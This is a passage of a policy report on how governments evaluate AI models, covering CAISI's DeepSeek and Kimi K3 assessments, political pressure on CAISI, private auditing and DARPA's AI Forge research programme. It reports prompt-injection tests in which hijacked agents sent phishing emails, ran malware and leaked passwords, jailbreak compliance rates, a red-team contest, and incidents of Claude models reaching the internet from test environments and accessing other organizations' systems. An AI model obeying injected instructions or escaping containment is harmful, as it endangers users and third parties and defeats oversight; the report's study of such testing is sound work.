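The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office employs more than 125 people, but most of them do work other than evaluation, such as helping companies apply the AI Act. The office's staff could not do all the technical work alone, so the Commission hires contractors for much of it. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, close to CAISI's appropriation for one year, to help assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

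In January 2025, France took a cheaper route by setting up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, as a partnership of four existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. This arrangement avoids duplicating staff and premises, but it also makes France's spending on evaluation hard to determine.

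Several Asian governments have attached their institutes to existing organizations. Japan put its institute inside a public agency for information technology in February 2024, and South Korea put one inside a state electronics laboratory that November. Singapore gave the role to a university centre that it had set up in 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars. It has specialized in tools and methods for testing the applications that businesses build on AI models, which suits a small country that uses many more models than it builds.

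Canada's 50-million-dollar institute, which shares the acronym CAISI with the American center, spends much of its money on outside research. China has no single counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025, is a network of universities, state research institutes and laboratories that represents the country at international meetings. Its members test models, but the association publishes no budget to compare with the British or American one.

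### One evaluation from start to finish

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an assessment of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. The AI Action Plan had called in July for studies of Chinese frontier models.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions and could not adjust the models during the test.

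The assessment used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also compared the cost of finishing a task. This is more useful than the price per word, because a model with a low price can still be expensive if it needs many more words to reach an answer. On 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. This was surprising because a low price was DeepSeek's main attraction.

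The starkest results came from the security tests. In one, CAISI had each model act as an agent, for example handling a user's email, and planted a malicious instruction in the material the agent would read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow it as those running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

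In another test, CAISI made plainly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to bypass a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His conclusion was far broader than the tests supported, and much of the criticism was really aimed at it.

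Eric Hartford, a developer known for releasing modified open-weight models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He correctly pointed out that CAISI had found no back door, spyware or hidden transfer of data in DeepSeek's weights, and that a company running the weights on its own computers sends nothing to China. This is a strong reply to Lutnick but a weaker objection to CAISI's tests, because an agent that obeys instructions from strangers is dangerous wherever it runs and whoever made it.

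A related complaint is that CAISI blamed DeepSeek's nationality for a weakness that is common in open-weight models. Tests by the technology company Cisco in January 2025 give this some support. Researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek R1 blocked none of them, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%, and OpenAI's closed o1-preview failed to block 26%. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one is too few to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Adding Llama would have made the comparison more informative.

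The cost comparison depends on what DeepSeek's users pay. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a university that runs one on idle chips pays a very different price from a company that buys access to a hosted version. The test of political narratives has a deeper problem, because CAISI looked for misleading claims made by the Chinese government but not for those made by the American government. The result therefore can't show which country's models are more truthful in general, though a buyer might reasonably want to know whether a model repeats the Chinese claims.

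DeepSeek's open weights help to settle some of these disputes, because anyone with enough computing power can download them and repeat the public benchmarks. That is impossible for a closed model once its developer withdraws it. Readers have to trust the private benchmark results. The security findings are the best supported, because the differences were large and Cisco had found similar weaknesses in R1 using a different method. They also went out of date quickly, because DeepSeek released an experimental successor to V3.1 the day before CAISI published.

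In 2026 CAISI evaluated two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The Wilson Center takes these publications as evidence of a working evaluation function rather than a one-off report. Repeated tests can also show whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing or closing, which a single test can't. The joint work with Britain gives foreign readers a reason to trust a result they might otherwise dismiss as American salesmanship.

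The Wilson Center found no public record of how federal agencies use the evaluation results when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure. It suggests that the AI industry's own confusion about what benchmarks mean may explain this. Obernolte had told a hearing in January that CAISI's evaluations were essential for giving regulators in each industry a "toolbox", MeriTalk reported. No regulator has said that it has used the evaluations, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments.

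### Guidelines for measuring AI

Benchmark results are confusing partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction, so another model that solves 65 may be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks and roughly four times the money. Many published comparisons omit the margin of error.

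In January 2026 NIST released a draft of recommended practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A companion report in February distinguished how well a model did on the questions in a test from how well it would do on similar questions it has not seen. People often confuse the two. The second usually matters more to a buyer, and estimates of it have a larger margin of error. These documents partly meet the AI Action Plan's call for guidelines. They cost little to produce and can improve thousands of tests that the government will never run.

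They are less help with agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would give the agent full marks even if it had made a serious mistake along the way. Catching the mistake requires examining every step, which takes much more of skilled people's time or another AI model that can be trusted to do it.

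Government officials disagree about how much of CAISI's effort should go into guidelines. In January 2026 Kratsios told Congress that the centre should focus on standards, because that is what NIST is good at. By July he was asking for resources to test models. The two jobs support each other, since people who never run tests tend to write poor guidance on testing, but with $10 million a year CAISI can do more of one only by doing less of the other. The House Science Committee has approved bills that would give NIST more work, including a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems and a pilot for documenting models.

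### Testbeds and outside evaluators

A benchmark can show that a model identifies crop diseases in photographs, but a developer needs a testbed to find out whether a farm robot using the model will work despite mud, glare and a broken sensor. According to the Wilson Center, NSF has funded AI testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless networks. NSF has also put $380 million into a network of automated laboratories that researchers can control remotely. Those laboratories are mainly for doing science with AI, so counting them as evaluation would make American spending on testing look far larger than it is.

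The European Union started earlier and was more systematic. In 2023 it opened four networks of facilities for testing AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities, with more than €220 million in funding over five years. The Commission pays half and the participating countries pay the rest. A small company can, for example, test a new surgical robot in a real hospital setting without having to persuade a hospital to take the whole risk. However, the facilities test products and do little to assess whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

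Governments also pay outsiders to find weaknesses or invent tests. UK AISI's first round of grants for research on AI's wider risks to society gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each. In 2025 it supported a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, with about $170,000 in prizes for making AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Every model failed at least some of the tests.

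In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organizations that were using AI, including banks and hospitals, with 16 specialist testing firms. The government wanted to learn what tests businesses need and to create a market for testing firms. In the United States, CAISI has little money for grants or contests of this size, and NIST's consortium of outside organizations relies on members who contribute their own time.

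Public money can make outside evaluators less dependent on fees from the companies they assess, but it cannot by itself give them special access to a closed model. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit evaluators' access and disregard their findings. A university group with a government grant but no agreement with the developer has to test the same public version as any other customer.

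## Should governments evaluate AI models themselves?

Governments have a good case for testing frontier models themselves when the danger involves weapons or cyberattacks, because companies and private auditors cannot easily get the classified knowledge these tests require. The case for government testing is weaker for ordinary product quality, which private testers can judge. In the United States, the most serious problem in 2026 was political control. Between April and June, the White House removed CAISI's director, had the centre take down an announcement and told it to stop publishing. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding.

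### The case for public evaluators

AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, so, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the same company builds the product and judges its safety. A bad result can delay a release the company is counting on for revenue, while a government tester earns the same salary whatever the result.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI evaluation with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. It buys its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. CAISI has no similar way to obtain a closed model before release.

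Classified knowledge matters for cyberattacks as well as for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, might recognize that a model has rediscovered a hacking technique the agency keeps secret, while the model's developer would have no way to know. Bullock argued that both political parties should want the government to have the staff, expertise and legal authority to guard against such risks (*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

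When a government evaluates AI models, buyers and regulators can all use the results. Companies test their models with different tasks and settings, so a bank can't compare two developers' safety reports to see which model is riskier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested several models on the same tasks. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline that Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's Chinese developer, had set for releasing the weights, which gave network defenders a little time to prepare.

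Government testing can also check the companies' own tests, some of which have gone wrong. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents too. An outside examiner might have noticed the weak containment, though a government laboratory could also fail to contain a model it tests.

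Support for government testing crosses the usual political lines. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the Manhattan Institute's free-market magazine, City Journal, argued that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity. OpenAI has also asked for the centre to have more money and responsibilities. A company's support for its own examiner may mean that the examiner is competent, or just that it is not very demanding.

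### Can a government test models well enough?

Bullock describes the science of evaluating AI as in its infancy, and the Kimi K3 assessment illustrates the problem. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

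Private testers have the same difficulties, so this is a reason to be modest about all AI testing, not to leave it to companies. Governments can also be candid about these limits, as UK AISI and CAISI were, while a company with a product to sell may be less willing to list them. However, people may treat a government's results as official and trust them more than ten attempts justify.

Lower pay makes it harder for the government to hire AI experts, but it has still hired some good ones. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended. Some experts will accept a lower salary for a few years of interesting public work, but they are less likely to do so if they expect a politician to fire them or suppress their results.

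Voluntary access is a weaker basis for government evaluation, but American companies have strong reasons to cooperate. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for nearly three weeks. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse a request for early access.

Such pressure gets testers access to models, but it is a poor substitute for a law that specifies what the government may demand and when. Five Democratic senators made this point in an August letter, CyberScoop reports. They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that even a justified intervention does harm if its standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They also noted that one Chinese AI company's share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under the controls.

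David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever runs it. CAISI's record suggests that the delay can be fairly short. CAISI (2026) finished a full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. The preliminary work on Kimi K3 took a week. Developers could shorten the delay further by giving evaluators access while they complete their own checks. But tests of long tasks take longer as agents improve, and a small centre would struggle if several companies wanted to release models in the same month.

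A government can also have a commercial stake. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society criticized the Commerce Department for making CAISI the industry's main point of contact. The department had also told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards. An evaluator with these duties has little reason to favour one American company over another, but it has a reason to make Chinese models look bad. Outsiders can at least check for that bias by repeating the public tests.

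### CAISI under political pressure

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House had him removed four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

A conflict of interest would have been a legitimate concern, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from his old employer and its competitors, but the usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about a former employer. Removing him sent a discouraging message to other candidates, because most people who can evaluate frontier models learned how at a frontier company.

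In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about agreements for CAISI to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no public explanation. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Removing the page did not itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI kept testing models.

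On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers who volunteer a covered model for 30 days of early access can also help choose the trusted partners who get it next.

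An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to the officials the lead agencies must consult. The order does not mention CAISI by name, and some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

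Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more about cyberattacks than CAISI does. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or models that escape their operators' control, so CAISI's broader testing is still necessary.

About a week after the order, Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, though it could continue its internal work. Later that month, CAISI had little say over the decision to block Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days beforehand, and Chris Fall, who had succeeded Burns, was briefed on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended mostly on a contest for influence among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

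Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, the appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI on an acting basis since. Also in July, the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

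### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The reported halt seems to conflict with the Wilson Center's August audit, which counts three CAISI evaluations from 2026 as published. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, before the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The evaluation of GLM-5.2 appeared on 17 July and that of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the halt either ended after about five weeks or had exceptions.

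CAISI's 2025 assessment of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, but the new reports left this out. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the centre no longer published such results. He also cited the Kimi K3 assessment, so he evidently knew that CAISI was still publishing some of its work.

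In November AP again reported that CAISI had stopped publishing. The Kimi K3 assessment, which the centre updated on 12 August, seems to be its latest. Most likely, officials stopped publication in June, allowed two reports on Chinese models in July, and have allowed little or nothing since.

The usefulness of government evaluations also depends on which models they cover. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's assessments of models from DeepSeek in September 2025 to Kimi K3 all concern Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. An American hospital or bank can learn from them why it should be wary of a Chinese model, but not much about the weaknesses of the American models it is more likely to buy.

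The White House has been secretive about its testing rules too. It finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies without an invitation would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework. A coalition letter that ARI (2026) published on 9 September urged the president to release it.

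Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But the Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can publish scores and general findings without giving instructions.

Congress could pass a law requiring CAISI to publish, but a similar law has not kept the Pentagon's weapons-testing reports public. The testing office must by law put its annual reports online, yet this year it moved them behind a login for holders of a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to extract weaknesses from the reports. The office had already lost about 74% of its staff. A publication law gives members of Congress grounds to object when an agency stops publishing, but they still have to make it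 comply.

### Is it better to be close to power?

In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November AP described a looser arrangement, in which officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

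Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others told AP that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument is serious, because CAISI's independence did little to help it in June, when its staff tested an important model but other people decided what to do about it.

The example of the British institute partly supports the argument. Like CAISI, UK AISI cannot order a company to do anything. But Transformer reports that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was formerly a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence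 agency.

Legal powers cannot explain the difference in influence, since neither body has any over developers. Money explains some of it, because officials have more reason to listen to an institute that tests more models and finds more flaws. But a larger budget would not have given CAISI a vote on Mythos and Fable, which it had already tested. Staff links seem to explain that part better. One of the people who oversee the tests already advises the prime minister, who can ask that adviser whether a model is dangerous.

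The comparison is limited because it involves only two countries and relies heavily on one publication's reporting. The stakes are also higher in the US, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so a government decision can cost them billions of dollars and attracts intense lobbying. British ministers rarely have to choose between following an evaluator's advice and letting a major British AI company release its next product.

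British officials also seem to have used their closeness differently. UK AISI continues to publish, and its work includes a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models that Clark (2026) discusses in *Import AI 465*. Under the American arrangement, CAISI officials would report to Cairncross, who was reportedly among those who told the centre to stop publishing. Informal reporting is a particularly poor design because outsiders can't tell who approved a finding or who asked for a change. Giving CAISI's director a formal White House role, with a rule that staff decide what goes into the findings, would keep most of the influence while reducing the risk.

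### Private auditors

The Trump administration's main alternative is for companies to hire their own examiners. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

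In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

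Auditors can do some things that CAISI can't. They can examine how a company monitors a model during training, read internal records and interview staff, whereas CAISI mostly tests the model itself. Audit firms can also match industry salaries and pass the cost on to their clients, so taxpayers don't have to pay to evaluate every new model.

The auditors' weakness is that the company chooses and pays them. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so a company can look for a firm whose methods suit it. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord gives the public no right to see their findings.

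Financial auditing has long had the same problem. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen both to audit its accounts and to advise it, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Private firms still audit listed companies, but in 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors.

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the wider bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would bring AI auditing closer to this model. According to Transformer, frontier companies would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. Transformer thought the whole bill had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, but its sponsors have tried to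 pass parts of it separately.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and fund the authority, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar AI body could afford good staff, but the largest developers would probably have the most say in its rules.

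H.R. 9363, the narrower bill that would put CAISI into law, would keep the centre as a government tester and call for a study of whether it should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. A security agency would have better access to secrets but would probably publish even less.

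| Arrangement | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Must they act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Government staff | No | No |
| June 2026 executive order | NSA and other agencies | No | No |
| White House accord | Auditor the company hires | No | A board committee should ensure it |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Private auditor with a CAISI licence | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its contractors | Yes | The Commission can require changes |

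Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. The draft bill suggests that it would help CAISI decide which auditors to license. To do that sensibly, CAISI has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and its staff would soon lose that ability if they stopped running tests themselves. CAISI could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests and run the classified ones itself. That would be cheaper than testing every model, but the auditors would have to show CAISI their methods and results, which the accord does not require.

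## How do governments fund interpretability and control research?

Governments pay for most of this research through university grants, usually worth between about $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The newest large programme, the American AI Forge, offers up to $1.5 million per project for one year, but there is no public sign that it has paid anyone yet. Britain's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and charities, and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. Both programmes face the difficulty that AI changes faster than research on it. The model being studied may no longer be in use by the end of a long grant, but a short grant may not give researchers enough time to find anything.

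### DARPA's first attempt

DARPA funded interpretability research from 2017 to 2021 through its Explainable AI programme. It paid 11 teams, mostly led by universities, to build systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some of the systems picked out images or videos for an analyst, and others controlled simulated vehicles or robots whose operators needed to know why the system had acted as it did.

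Unusually for the field, the teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. A 2021 retrospective by DARPA's managers reported that volunteers preferred systems that provided explanations, but the explanations did not always help them do the job. Explanations helped most when the task was hard or the system was wrong. Some took so much effort to read that people did worse with them.

An explanation of a model's output can also be convincing but false. In 2018, researchers mostly at Google scrambled the weights of image-recognition models, then applied popular methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced the model's output. With some methods, the highlights barely changed even though the model had been wrecked, so they could not have been describing how it worked.

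The Explainable AI programme left behind a collection of free software and, probably more important, people who knew the subject. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a team that the programme partly funded found units inside an image-generating model that corresponded to objects such as trees. When the researchers switched off the tree units, trees disappeared from the pictures. David Bau, then a doctoral student on that team, now runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility for studying the insides of large models. The software became outdated sooner, because the teams had built most of it for image recognition and simulated robots, and ChatGPT came out the year after the programme ended.

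### How AI Forge works

AI Forge has much shorter projects, and DARPA plans to revise its list of research problems every six months. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge a little over ten months after the AI Action Plan called for it.

At a workshop in January 2026, DARPA brought together the future users of the research to agree on a list of problems for it to address. The participants included eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. Universities will do the research, but DARPA does not mention any university researchers among the participants.

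In June, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute to its *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each had three weeks to send a single response, approved by a senior administrator. Nearly 130 replied, which DARPA takes as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. That reading is generous, because responding put a university on DARPA's list of potential partners, which gave any university that might want the money later a good reason to reply.

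GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, sets out the path to an award:

1. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, sends the universities a call for proposals.
2. Each interested university submits an abstract of up to five pages about one of the listed problems.
3. AI Forge's Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their ideas, in person or online, and the council chooses the winners.
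5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

The council therefore makes both decisions about who gets funded, and Riverside Research handles the paperwork. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research funder, but does not say who sits on the council.

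A university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If it sends several, the reviewers read the first one that meets the rules and ignore the rest. This keeps reviewing quick, since even 130 abstracts would total no more than 650 pages, and it stops a few famous universities from flooding the competition. But MIT, which has many research groups in the field, gets the same single entry as a university with only one such group, so its administrators have to choose between their own researchers before any outside expert has reviewed their work. However, researchers can join other universities' teams without using up their own university's entry.

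DARPA originally described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". For the first cycle, it set a cap of $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. If a university adds 50% to direct research costs for buildings and administration, that leaves $1 million for the research itself, which would pay ten postdoctoral researchers for a year at $100,000 each, including benefits.

Computing does not count towards the cap. Teams estimate the cloud computing and AI model credits they will need, and there is no fixed ceiling. This is one of the best features of the design. Under an all-inclusive cap, a team would have to choose between hiring another researcher and running a larger experiment, and universities with their own supercomputers would start with a big advantage.

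The rules on who can take part are stricter. National laboratories are excluded. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and the leader must spend at least 20% of their working time on it. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can be technical lead but not co-leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs a written justification, and DARPA must give its approval before the pitch stage. Like the clearances that some government testers need, these rules will make it harder to involve foreign researchers.

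The results should be easier to share. DARPA warned universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share their intellectual property with the other members of AI Forge. The later rules for applicants go further and list Apache 2.0, which allows even commercial use, as the preferred open-source licence. DARPA also treats the work as fundamental research, the government's term for research that universities can normally publish.

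DARPA tells AI companies that taking part can gain them credibility in national security and help them shape how the government checks the next generation of AI systems. A company that helps choose the research problems and later sells to the Pentagon has an interest in choosing problems its own products can solve. In return, universities are supposed to get access to frontier models, which most of them could not otherwise study at scale. It is less clear whether researchers will be able to see inside these models, which they need to do to find the internal cause of an answer. Credits normally buy only a closed model's answers. Unless a company agrees to give more access, these researchers will have to use open-weight models.

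### What AI Forge is buying

The first cycle had 15 research problems, which DARPA calls challenges, with five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

One interpretability challenge is identifying what causes a model's behaviour. Many existing methods can show that something in a satellite photograph was associated with the model's answer, but not that the model relied on it. Researchers can test for reliance by switching off the matching internal pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model relies on shadows, they can predict that it will miss missile sites on cloudy days, when shadows are faint, and test that prediction on new photographs. DARPA wants to turn such academic demonstrations into a tool that operators can use before relying on a model.

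Another challenge is to explain failures that emerge only after many steps, without looking inside the model. For example, an agent managing military supplies might take 500 steps and end by sending fuel to the wrong base. The mistake may have been a misread email at step 12. A simple way to find it is to restart the agent several times from step 250, keeping everything that happened before. If the agent usually fails again, the cause is in the first half, and if it usually succeeds, the cause is in the second.

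Halving the search range each round narrows 500 steps to one in about nine rounds. With 20 repetitions per round, because agents don't behave identically every time, the search would need about 180 runs, compared with 10,000 for checking every step separately. But this method fails if several small errors combined to cause the problem, or if the agent changed something in the real world that nobody can reset. DARPA says current methods work mainly over short sequences, and it wants tools that also keep reliable records while a system is in use.

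A third interpretability challenge is scale. Experts now spend a lot of time explaining a single behaviour of a single model, and there are too few of them to do this for every system the military uses. DARPA wants software that produces explanations automatically and suits them to the reader, since a mechanic and a commander need to know different things about the same failure. The software may write fluent explanations that are wrong. One way to check an explanation is to ask people, only some of whom have read it, to predict what the model will do in 100 new cases. If the readers predict no better than the others, they have learned nothing useful about the model from the explanation.

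In the control challenges, DARPA wants models that recognize when they are unsure and ask a person for guidance if the stakes are high. It wants operators to know where every part of a system came from, including parts that another AI wrote. It also wants to keep agents within firm limits, correct them quickly when they go wrong, and use tests to predict how they will behave in real use. The robustness challenges include protecting models from corrupted training data.

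DARPA has since replaced the 15 challenges with nine. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists them under four areas. The new area is "AI assurance", which means justifying trust in a system for a particular job.

| Area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Internal causes; failures after many steps; automatic explanations; agents' decisions; judging AI-produced science | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
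| Control | Steerable models; origin of components; containment; correction during use; predictive tests | Enforcing limits; steering as goals change; AI that does research on its own |
| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; recovery after an attack |
| Assurance | None | Checking science beyond human expertise; keeping trust up to date |

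Much of this is reorganization. Judging AI-produced science moved from interpretability to assurance, which also seems to include a successor to the old challenge on predictive tests. The clearest addition is control of AI systems that run research and experiments on their own, which the first list mentioned only as one use for containment. Automatic explanation and the origin of components no longer have their own headings, but a team working on either could probably fit its proposal under a broader one.

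Revising the list often should prevent a repeat of the Explainable AI programme, whose tools were out of date soon after it ended. It also makes reapplying harder, because a rejected team can resubmit an improved proposal about six months later only if it still matches something on the new list.

### Has AI Forge made any awards?

There is no public record of an award. DARPA had closed the first cycle by late August 2026. At that time, GovSignals' platform showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The schedule for the next cycle was due on 23 October.

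The Pentagon mentioned AI Forge again on 8 October, when it announced an agreement to work more closely with NSF. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative. The announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives the same figure but does not specify how many years it covers or how DARPA and NSF will split the cost, and it names no winning teams.

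Some universities may have signed subcontracts since August without announcing them, but the programme is at an early stage. A team that started in September 2026 would not have to demonstrate anything until September 2027. $40 million would pay for about 26 projects at $1.5 million each if none of it went on computing or administration. DARPA expects to make only "several" awards a year, so most of the roughly 130 universities that expressed interest will get nothing for a long time.

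### Longer American grants and shared equipment

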